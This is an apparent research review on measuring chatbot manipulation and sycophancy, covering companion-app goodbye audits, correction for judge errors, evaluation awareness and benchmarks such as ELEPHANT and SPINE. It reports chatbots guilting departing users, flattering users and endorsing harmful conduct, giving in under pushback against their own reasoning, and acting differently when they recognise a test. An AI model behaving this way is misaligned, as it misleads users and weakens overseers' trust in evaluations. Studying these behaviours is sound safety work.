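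This audit tested real products with their own hidden instructions and used human labellers, so it avoids two weaknesses of the Reddit and DarkBench studies. But it can't show who is responsible for the behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. If a character's creator had written it to be clingy, its pleading would be part of the role and not spontaneous. The operators may also have asked for such replies in system prompts that outsiders can't see. A regulator would need to know the source of the pressure, even though it may matter little to a user who wants to leave.

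The rates apply only to goodbyes, and most conversations don't contain one. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real chatbot conversations and found a goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the set.

They also tested whether the manipulative replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received a randomly chosen reply. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average, while those who got one of five manipulative replies stayed 42 to 98 seconds. The most effective reply was the mild "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which raised further messages from 0.23 to 3.60 per person.

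Some of this extra "engagement" came from people who were trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants answered a manipulative reply, and found that 75.4% of those participants repeated that they wanted to go. The experiment also told people when to say goodbye, so few of them had somewhere else to be. People who really need to leave might be quicker to ignore the chatbot.

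### What developers' system cards test

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. The manipulation tests in recent cards mostly concern misuse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether a version trained to be helpful without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the targets were simulated and that the test appears saturated, meaning models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. The card for the newer Mythos 5.2 also has a section on malicious influence campaigns, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

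A test of this kind gives the model a campaign to run, so the consumer group can't use it to learn how often Claude uses guilt on someone who asks about a warranty.

OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6 Astra is closer to ordinary use because some of it comes from real users' requests. The company reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests made to the deployed product. But this result concerns harmful requests and doesn't give a rate of unprompted manipulation. OpenAI added in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

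Akbulut and colleagues' simulated help-only condition, which had a cue rate of 1.9%, is the closest Google DeepMind's published experiments come to an audit of a default assistant. That rate could be low or merely unreliable, depending on how often the judge was wrong.

### How judge errors distort a rare rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of manipulative replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of manipulation is θ, the judge flags a share of replies equal to

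p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term is correct detections and the second is false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of an assistant's replies as manipulative. The true rate of manipulation is then (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 260 are manipulative, and the judge catches 208 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,740 acceptable replies, or 292, so more than half of the 500 flagged replies are acceptable.

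The table shows what happens to the same 5% if the judge's specificity is slightly different and its sensitivity stays at 80%.

| Specificity | True rate | Flagged replies that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 19% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 38% |
| 97% | 2.6% | 58% |
| 96% | 1.3% | 79% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% |

A difference of one percentage point in specificity can therefore halve the estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 70%, with specificity at 97%, would raise the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.0%. When the behaviour is rare, almost all replies are acceptable, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

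A judge with a specificity of 98.1% would flag 1.9% of replies from a model that never manipulated anyone. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was 95% accurate on clear examples, so the help-only figure of 1.9% is, on its own, consistent with a true rate of zero.

Researchers have to estimate both numbers from a calibration set, a sample of replies labelled by people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for deciding how many replies of each kind to label. A calibration set can easily be too small for a rare behaviour. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the labels of a judge that decided whether pairs of review comments made similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 positive examples and 91 of 94 negative ones. If a judge with those results flagged 5% of an assistant's replies,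 the estimated true rate would be 2.2%. If it had made one more mistake on the negative examples, the estimate would be 0.9%.

To estimate a specificity of about 97% to within half a percentage point, researchers need roughly 4,500 acceptable replies labeled by humans. With sensitivity fixed at 80%, this would narrow the estimate of the true rate in the example to between 2.0% and 3.2%. It would take less work to have people reread all 500 flagged replies and remove the false alarms, but the researchers would still have to estimate how many manipulative replies the judge missed.

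Missed cases can be the larger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an AI judge that monitored automated agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. In one deployment, the judge reported no defects. The paper estimates that if such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because the paper measured the judge's sensitivity on types of failure rather than individual replies. Still, a reported rate near zero from such a judge would give a company little evidence that failures are rare.

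Comparisons between assistants are safer, as long as the judge has the same error rates on each. The difference between their flagged rates is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration set for several models depends on the assumption of equal error rates. That assumption could fail if one assistant is chattier than another, because a judge might mistake friendly small talk for flattery and flag more of the chatty assistant's acceptable replies. The safest course is to label a separate calibration sample for each assistant.

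### Simulated users

An audit that uses simulated users can get the rate of manipulative cues wrong even if every label is correct. Akbulut and colleagues found that simulated participants elicited more than twice as many manipulative cues as human participants did, and correcting for judge errors would not remove that difference.

Some of the differences begin with the opening message. One of the Reddit posts in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit came from someone who put off sleeping out of dread of the next day, counted the hours left before getting up, and wanted the world to freeze at night so they could have some peace. The simulated user instead asked whether anyone else stayed up late to "hold onto the quiet of the night" despite worrying about being tired the next day. This version loses most of the distress but still sounds like a question for a forum. An assistant might give the original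 post a much more reassuring reply.

The simulated users also kept to one style throughout. A real person may start by venting, calm down and then ask for facts, and an assistant's behaviour may depend on those shifts. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to real conversations.

In the companion-app audit, the script may have encouraged the replies that the researchers were counting. GPT-4o, playing the user, was told to ask follow-up questions to draw out detailed, engaging answers, and after four exchanges it abruptly said goodbye. A reply such as "You're leaving already?" makes more sense then than at the natural end of a conversation. The apps may still reply this way to real users, but perhaps less often when people leave at a natural point. The researchers could test this by varying when and how the simulated user says goodbye.

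An audit with simulated users remains useful for finding problems and comparing products under identical conditions. It can also avoid exposing people in distress to a chatbot that might make things worse, which would be hard to justify. But to estimate how often problems occur with real users, researchers need at least a smaller sample of real conversations to check how far the simulated ones differ from them.

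### Models that recognise a test

An assistant may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being audited. Anthropic checks for this by giving an investigator transcripts from its automated behavioural audits to review, along with access to the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives a figure of between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models.

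These figures show how often recognition influenced the model, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In cheema's view, readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in Anthropic's results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose the consumer group finds manipulation in 2% of conversations, and the assistant recognises the test in 43% of them. If the assistant never manipulates anyone when it recognises a test, all the manipulation occurred in the other 57% of conversations, where the rate is 2/0.57, or 3.5%. If recognition makes no difference, the rate is 2% everywhere. So recognition at this level would not hide a common behaviour, unless the investigators had missed many cases. A plain question about a warranty may also give the assistant fewer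 clues that it is being tested than Anthropic's audits do.

The group could write two versions of each request, one natural and one with obvious signs of a test, and compare how often each behaviour occurs. This would be better than comparing conversations in which the model did and did not recognise the test, because a model may recognise tests mainly in the odder scenarios. If the rates are the same in both versions, recognition probably has little effect on that behaviour. If the assistant uses guilt less often when the signs are obvious, the group should treat its measured rate of guilt as a lower estimate.

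### Replaying real conversations

Both problems are smaller if the requests come from real users. A developer can take a stored conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply. The user's messages keep their original spelling mistakes and digressions, and the model has less reason to suspect a test. If the developer draws the conversations at random, they can also estimate how often opportunities for manipulation arise. OpenAI's production requests also contain real users' words, but they can't be used to estimate that frequency because the company selected challenging ones.

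A replay can only test one reply at a time, because the user's later messages in the stored conversation were responses to a different model. Suppose the old assistant praised the restaurant plan, and the woman then asked how to transfer her savings. A new assistant might warn her instead, and nobody knows how she would have replied. The developer can have a language model continue the conversation in her place, but then the user is simulated again.

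Cutting the conversation later, at her question about the transfer, leaves the old assistant's praise in the transcript, where it appears to be the new assistant's own words. The new assistant may keep praising the plan to stay consistent, although it would have been franker from the beginning. Replaying only the first message avoids this, but misses any pressure that builds up over several turns. Comparing replies at the first message and at later ones would at least show whether the old assistant's behaviour carries over.

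The stored text may also leave out things that shaped the original reply, such as the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, an uploaded file or that day's search results. For example, if the business plan for the friend's restaurant is missing, the new assistant might give vague encouragement because it has no details to criticise.

Outsiders can rarely run such a replay, since the conversations are private and the developer holds them. A consumer group could ask people to donate theirs, but people who had confided in a chatbot about a debt or a failing marriage might well refuse. Guilt or flattery from the chatbot may matter most in those conversations.

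## Measuring sycophancy

Akbulut and colleagues' simulations suggested that assistants apply pressure mainly when somebody has given them a side to argue or a product to sell. To flatter someone, an assistant needs only some sign of what that person hopes to hear, which people usually give when they describe a plan, a quarrel or a poem they have written. Because this can happen in almost any conversation, sycophancy is the main candidate for spontaneous influence.

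Training may also encourage sycophancy. Developers tune models on people's choices between replies, and *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that datasets of these choices reward sycophantic replies.

### Whether flattery is manipulation

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif et al., 2026), a review of research on chatbots, lists sycophancy among the ways chatbots manipulate users' opinions, often without the users noticing. People ask for advice to get an outside view, but a sycophantic assistant returns their own view as if it were independent. The woman with the restaurant plan may mistake the chatbot's praise for a second opinion.

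On the other hand, agreeing with someone puts no pressure on them, and much agreement is ordinary kindness. Someone who tells a nervous friend that her speech went well is hardly manipulating her. Cheng and colleagues point out that the same validating words may comfort one person and mislead another, and that indirect advice is considered polite in some cultures.

A sycophantic reply is manipulative if it weakens the person's reasoning. Praise that hides a serious flaw in the restaurant plan does this, because the woman would have taken the flaw into account. Slightly overpraising a poem probably doesn't. A tester can count sycophantic replies without deciding which are manipulative, but shouldn't then report the count as a rate of manipulation.

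### Questions with a correct answer

Sycophancy is easiest to measure when the question has a correct answer. The tester asks for the capital of Australia, then asks again in a fresh conversation and adds "I think it's Sydney." Nothing else differs between the two prompts. If the model says Canberra the first time and Sydney the second, the stated opinion probably caused the change.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports early tests of this kind, and later studies often start from it. The paper looked at models that gave less accurate answers to match the user's stated answer, changed their feedback to suit the user's preferences, and repeated a mistake in the user's question.

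The tester also needs to test cases where the user's opinion is right, because some changed answers are improvements. Suppose two models each get 150 of 200 questions right when the user gives no opinion. For each model, the tester then states a wrong answer to the 150 questions it got right and the correct answer to the 50 it got wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes (right to wrong) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
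| Warranted changes (wrong to right) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| All changes | 65 | 35 |

Users talk both models out of a correct answer equally often, and model B also sticks to most of its mistakes when the user corrects them. Counting all changes would still make model A look almost twice as sycophantic as model B. A better summary gives the percentage of answers each model changes when the user is right and when the user is wrong, or the difference between the two. Model A is 50 percentage points more likely to change its answer when the user is right, and model B is 10 points less likely.

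Some answers would have changed even if the user had given no opinion, since models don't always answer the same question the same way. If the tester repeats the 150 questions without the opinion and 6 answers become wrong, then only about 24 of the 30 harmful changes are due to the user's opinion, and the rate falls from 20% to 16%.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) deals with unstable answers by keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the answer options change places. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion changes the answer. This rate can rise with the number of wrong opinions tried, which matters when comparing it with other rates. If a tester tries three wrong opinions on each question, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the rate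 is about 27%, although a user who states one wrong opinion changes the answer only 10% of the time.

A count of final answers can also miss a failure to communicate. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to requests for information that contained a false statement. Models often surrounded their corrections with affirmative phrases and hedges. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, readers could mistake a correction for a neutral reply or even for agreement. A tester would be right to mark the content of such a reply as correct, but the user may still believe the false statement.

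### Questions without one

When a question has no answer that can be looked up, such as whether a woman should invest in her friend's restaurant, researchers compare the model's verdict with what people say about the same case.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) made this comparison for 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. It used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts. Among replies that explicitly took a position on the user's action, the study measured the share that endorsed it.

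| Material | People | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| Conflicts in which the community blamed the user | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful conduct | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure is in percentage points and appears to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of material, which are 48, 51 and 47 points. For requests for advice, the models endorsed the user about 2.2 times as often as humans did. The other two gaps depend on a human rate of zero. The researchers got that rate for the conflicts by selecting posts where the community had blamed the user, and they assumed it for the harmful conduct.

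The harmful conduct included lying about when one had sent documents and copying a supervisor's signature onto unapproved work. Most replies took no explicit position on the conduct, so the 47% is not a share of all replies. Models explicitly endorsed the conduct in between 4% and 18% of all replies to the harmful statements, depending on the model, according to the counts in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study.

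The choice of denominator also changes the comparison with people. The models explicitly endorsed the user in an average of 25% of all replies to the requests for advice, and people did so in 12%, a gap of 13 points instead of 48. Two of the 11 models no longer clearly exceeded the human rate.

Cheng and colleagues left out the replies that took no position because they were hard to label consistently. Two trained annotators agreed on 84% of the replies when they only had to say whether a reply endorsed the action, but on 49% when they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. Leaving these replies out makes the labels more reliable, but it may also hide some sycophancy. If the woman asks how to transfer her savings to her friend and the chatbot just explains how, she may well take that as approval. A study should therefore report both rates.

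The human baseline is slanted because much of it comes from the comments that Reddit users liked best, and strangers on a forum can be blunter than the friend a person would otherwise have asked. The models were much more sycophantic than these commenters, but the gap may be smaller when they are compared with a loyal friend.

### Both sides of the same quarrel

A model might endorse more people than Reddit does because it has more lenient standards and applies them to everyone. The ELEPHANT benchmark includes a test designed to separate different moral standards from flattery. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose authors the community had cleared, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one of their examples, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after an insult, and in the rewritten post the mother asks whether she was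 wrong to insult her daughter. The model may answer only that the writer is or isn't at fault. For each pair, let s be 1 if the model clears the original writer and s′ be 1 if it clears the other party. The score for moral sycophancy is the average of

s × s′,

which is the share of conflicts in which the model clears both. Over the 11 models, it was 48%.

Clearing both sides of a quarrel is stronger evidence of sycophancy than a high endorsement rate, because a model with unusual morals but no tendency to flatter should still pick one side of most quarrels. It doesn't rule out leniency, since a model that cleared 70% of writers at random would clear both sides in 49% of pairs. The model might also judge that neither party behaved badly enough to deserve the forum's label, and the test has no separate answer for that. A tester could check by describing each quarrel in the third person and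 asking who was at fault. If the model then blames one party, its earlier verdicts depended on who was asking.

ELEPHANT also measures three other forms of sycophancy and subtracts the human rate of each from the model's rate. When asked for advice, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models gave indirect guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%.

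These three scores mix flattery with politeness. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. A chatbot that wrote "I can see how much this restaurant means to you, but the plan would probably lose your savings" would score as validating. The framing score was also high for correct replies when *FIGS* varied their style. Training a model to lower these scores might therefore make it colder without making it more honest.

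Different tests can also rank the same model very differently. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of ELEPHANT, found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of eight models, whereas Fanous and colleagues had ranked it the most sycophantic in a test with factual answers. A company that wants an assistant for personal advice therefore can't rely on a score from a factual test.

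### What approval does to people

For the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US to find out whether such replies affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from an AI or a person. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

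The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got approval and people who got disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
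| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant agreeing that one should apologise, improve the situation or change something about oneself. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. People rated the supposed AI less highly than the supposed person, but approval from either affected their judgement about equally.

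The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The one-point difference in how right people felt they were could therefore come from the approval, the criticism or both. The second version criticised everyone, so it wasn't an honest adviser. The researchers had also chosen conflicts in which either side might have a point, so some people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

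This is an instructed study in the sense that Cheng and colleagues told the chatbot to endorse users. They also gave standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, and these models endorsed users about as often as the instructed chatbot did. However, as in any replay of a stored conversation, the earlier replies may have influenced the new ones. Testing whether people who consult an ordinary assistant end up with worse judgements than people who ask someone else would require trials with a different comparison group.

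The live chats also suggest that testers could measure sycophancy by counting how often a chatbot raises the other person's point of view. The approving chatbot did this in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving one. Yet users rarely seem to notice the difference. In their written comments, 7% of people who got approval and 8% of those who got disapproval described the AI as objective or unbiased. This supports the view that sycophancy works partly because people mistake it for independent judgement, but the evidence is weak because so few people mentioned objectivity.

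### Pressure over many turns

Users who don't get the answer they want often ask again. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long seven models would hold a correct position against a user who wouldn't accept it.

Each conversation began with a question that assumed something false, such as that stoplights use weight sensors in the road. After each reply, a second model, playing the user, chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a one-sentence objection. It could never concede and had to make a new argument every time. An AI judge scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0 meant that the tested model had stated the falsehood as true in its own voice. Tang and colleagues called this a collapse and ended the conversation at that point, or after 25 turns if there was no collapse.

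The published collapse rates include questions that a model got wrong in its first reply. Those errors show ignorance rather than sycophancy, so the last two columns below give rates recalculated for only the questions that the model first answered correctly. The table leaves out the seventh model, an untuned base model that often repeated itself.

| Model | Wrong at the start | Published rate, 5 turns | Published rate, 25 turns | Recalculated, 5 turns | Recalculated, 25 turns |
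|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 48% | 97% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 57% | 90% | 32% | 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 37% | 57% | 88% | 32% | 81% |

The two small Olmo models have the highest published rates of giving way at five turns, but their corrected rates are lower than those of Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Their test may have been easier, since the questions they answered correctly were probably the simpler ones. At 25 turns the comparison is less fair, because the Olmo models could see only the ten most recent turns.

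All the models did better on a second set of 100 questions, which took a stereotype for granted. After 25 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the stereotype in 20% of conversations and Gemini in 62%. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models to reject stereotypes but not to hold on to facts. These percentages exclude some harmful replies. For example, one model refused to say that the people of a country were thieves but advised a traveller to act as if they were.

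Judge errors can add up in this test because a single false alarm ends the conversation. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies as collapses, 22% of conversations with a model that never collapsed would be counted as collapsing within 25 turns. That error rate could explain GPT-5.6 Terra's 20% on stereotypes, but not rates above 90%.

Tang and colleagues examined collapses in the four models whose reasoning was available. In 50% to 89% of them, depending on the model and the type of question, the written reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek, for example, gave way at turn 12 of the stoplight conversation. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Of the forms of sycophancy that researchers have measured, this is the closest to deception.

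These rates measure how well a model resists a determined opponent, and few users argue for a falsehood 25 times with a new fallacy each time. The rates also depend heavily on the opponent's strength. DeepSeek collapsed within five turns on 50% of questions against the adaptive user and on 20% against a fixed script. To estimate how often models give way in ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often real users push back, and for how long.

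More turns don't always produce more sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images as well as text, and measured how often their reasoning became sycophantic under pressure from the user. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the rate was 37% when the pressure came in a single turn and 11% when it came over several turns. Mistral Small 4 also did slightly better over several turns. So a tester can't assume that a model that passes a short test will fail a long one, or the reverse.

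The user in SPINE is always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include conversations in which the model starts with a mistake and the user is right to persist.

### Too much agreement and too little

A model that contradicts everyone is no better an adviser than one that agrees with everyone. The band model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with its rising and falling curves, penalises both errors. In full, the chance of a good reply is

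P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the case. The factor A makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrower bands, which keeps that chance near one half at either limit.

As an illustration, let θ be the tendency to agree, from −3 for an assistant that contradicts everybody to +3 for one that agrees with everything. Suppose one restaurant plan is promising but has a flaw that its author can fix, so that the band runs from −1 to 1. A second plan would almost certainly lose her savings, so its band runs from −3 to −1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives these chances of a good reply:

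| Tendency to agree | Promising plan | Ruinous plan |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7% | 100% |
| −1 | 57% | 57% |
| 0 | 100% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | Less than 0.1% |

If a benchmark contained only ruinous plans, the assistant at −2 would get a perfect score, even though it discourages nearly everyone who has a promising plan. *FIGS* has a real example of this problem in its cold replies, which were written to get the lowest possible scores on ELEPHANT's measures of validation, indirectness and framing. Most of them failed *FIGS*'s own check for suitable validation.

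The model is limited in describing agreement because it gives each assistant one fixed value of θ, and no single value suits both plans. A good adviser would encourage the first woman and warn the second, which takes the ability to tell the plans apart. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone, and the same may well be true of sycophancy.

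They mention sycophancy as an example of a propensity but didn't test it. Their experiments covered risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and answering without enough knowledge. The battery of 28 propensities that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 doesn't include sycophancy either. The nearest entries are agreeableness, conformity, and answering without enough knowledge. An agreeable assistant isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it can give bad news kindly. The conformity set has 48 questions, the fewest in the battery.

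Each question in the battery also penalises either too much of a tendency or too little, but never both. A version for sycophancy could still work if it had enough questions of both kinds. Ideally, it would also include some like the one about the promising plan, where an assistant can go wrong in either direction.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. The update had passed the company's checks before release. Cheng and colleagues argue that the episode shows sycophancy can go unnoticed until after release when developers have no tools to detect it in conversations without a correct answer. A test of factual knowledge, for example, would not show that a model praises bad business plans.

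A test of endorsement might have missed the change as well. Cheng and colleagues measured the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came before the withdrawn update. When this version took a position in reply to a request for advice, it endorsed the user 91% of the time, so even a much more flattering update could have raised the figure by at most 9 points. To compare versions of a model, developers need a measure that is not already close to its maximum, such as the strength of the praise or the share of all replies that endorse the user.

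They also need to test the product that people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that social sycophancy differs between consumer chat apps and the programming interface through which researchers usually reach the same models. Companies often tune the apps for warmth and rapport, which overlap with what ELEPHANT measures. A low score obtained through the programming interface is therefore weak evidence of how a company's app will answer the woman with the restaurant plan.

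## Testing how an ordinary assistant changes people's beliefs and choices

An audit can show that a chatbot praised the restaurant plan. Testing whether the praise led the woman to invest requires a trial with human participants, in which nobody tells the assistant to persuade them.

### How the trial works

Suppose researchers recruit people who expect to make a large investment in the next month. They ask each person what they believe about the investment and what they intend to do. They then randomly assign each person either to consult an ordinary assistant or to use whatever they would have used without it. Everyone asks their own questions. Afterwards, the researchers ask about beliefs and intentions again, and a month later they find out who invested.

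As in an audit, the test has to use the assistant as people normally encounter it. The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) doesn't meet this requirement, because it had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income.

The task in a trial should also resemble what people do with AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 messages that users sent to AI systems about politics. In 64.7% of them the user wanted information or an explanation, and 13.0% involved writing or drafting. A trial that makes people debate a chatbot therefore tests an unusual kind of conversation.

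The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to the usual source. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a conversation, but that identifying the effect of what came up in it requires further assumptions. For example, if people who received more praise invested more often, they may already have been more enthusiastic, and their enthusiasm may have prompted the praise.

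### What people would have used instead

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows how much the comparison group matters. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Before and after doing the research, everyone rated true and false statements and gave their political views on all four topics, so the two topics each person did not research served as a comparison with no new information.

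Compared with those topics, people who used a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. They also moved towards progressive views. People who used a search engine moved in the same direction by about the same amount, so the shift apparently came from researching the topics and not from the chatbot. Without the search engine group, readers might have concluded that the chatbots had pushed people to the left.

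Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet resources, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

"As effectively as" overstates the UK result. On the scale of the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range in both directions, so the study did not establish equivalence, and the chatbots could have been noticeably better or worse than search.

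Comparing a chatbot with a search engine is also less informative now that search engines show AI summaries. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock pages of search results. People who saw a summary that the researchers had designed to take a stance reported attitudes closer to that stance than people who saw no summary. A search group today may therefore also be reading AI text, so the measured difference between chatbot and search could disappear even if both were changing people's minds.

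For personal questions, people's usual source of advice is often another person, and there is less evidence on how assistants compare with that source. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts rated advice from language models above the most upvoted advice on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. This comparison does not cover what people did with the advice. A trial would have to send some participants to a friend or a professional, whose advice varies far more than a search engine's results.

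Researchers can also compare assistants with different slants. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) compared chatbots instructed to favour one political side with a neutral model. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the topics included obscure ones like covenant marriages, and people who talked to a biased model were more likely to shift towards its side. This comparison measures how much a slant matters, but it can't detect a slant that the "neutral" model has too.

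### Default and slanted accounts of history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these comparisons in one experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of Ethnic Studies. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. For two of the three GPT-4o versions, the researchers used survey data to give the model liberal or conservative opinions to write from. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher.

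After each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

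The default account made people's opinions more liberal than Wikipedia did, but less liberal than the deliberately liberal account did. Only the default result is evidence about spontaneous influence, because the experimenters asked for the other two slants.

The evidence for the default effect is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of the liberal framing, which moved liberals, moderates and conservatives. When Shu and colleagues analyzed these groups separately, they found no effect of the default account in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. The overall effect may be real but small, or it may be partly due to chance.

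Even if the effect is real, the experiment wouldn't show which text is slanted, because Wikipedia's account may be slanted too. Both events involve left-wing causes. The researchers found that GPT-4o also gave many similar events a liberal framing, whether or not it was told to act as a historian, but they didn't test how those accounts affect readers. Participants also read a finished text on a subject they hadn't chosen, and they couldn't ask what it left out, as a chatbot user can.

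### Slant that comes from the model itself

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether language models show a political slant in conversation when they are not told to take a side. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 935 US voters, most of whom had five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models presented views favourable to Biden, whatever the participant's own position, and Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

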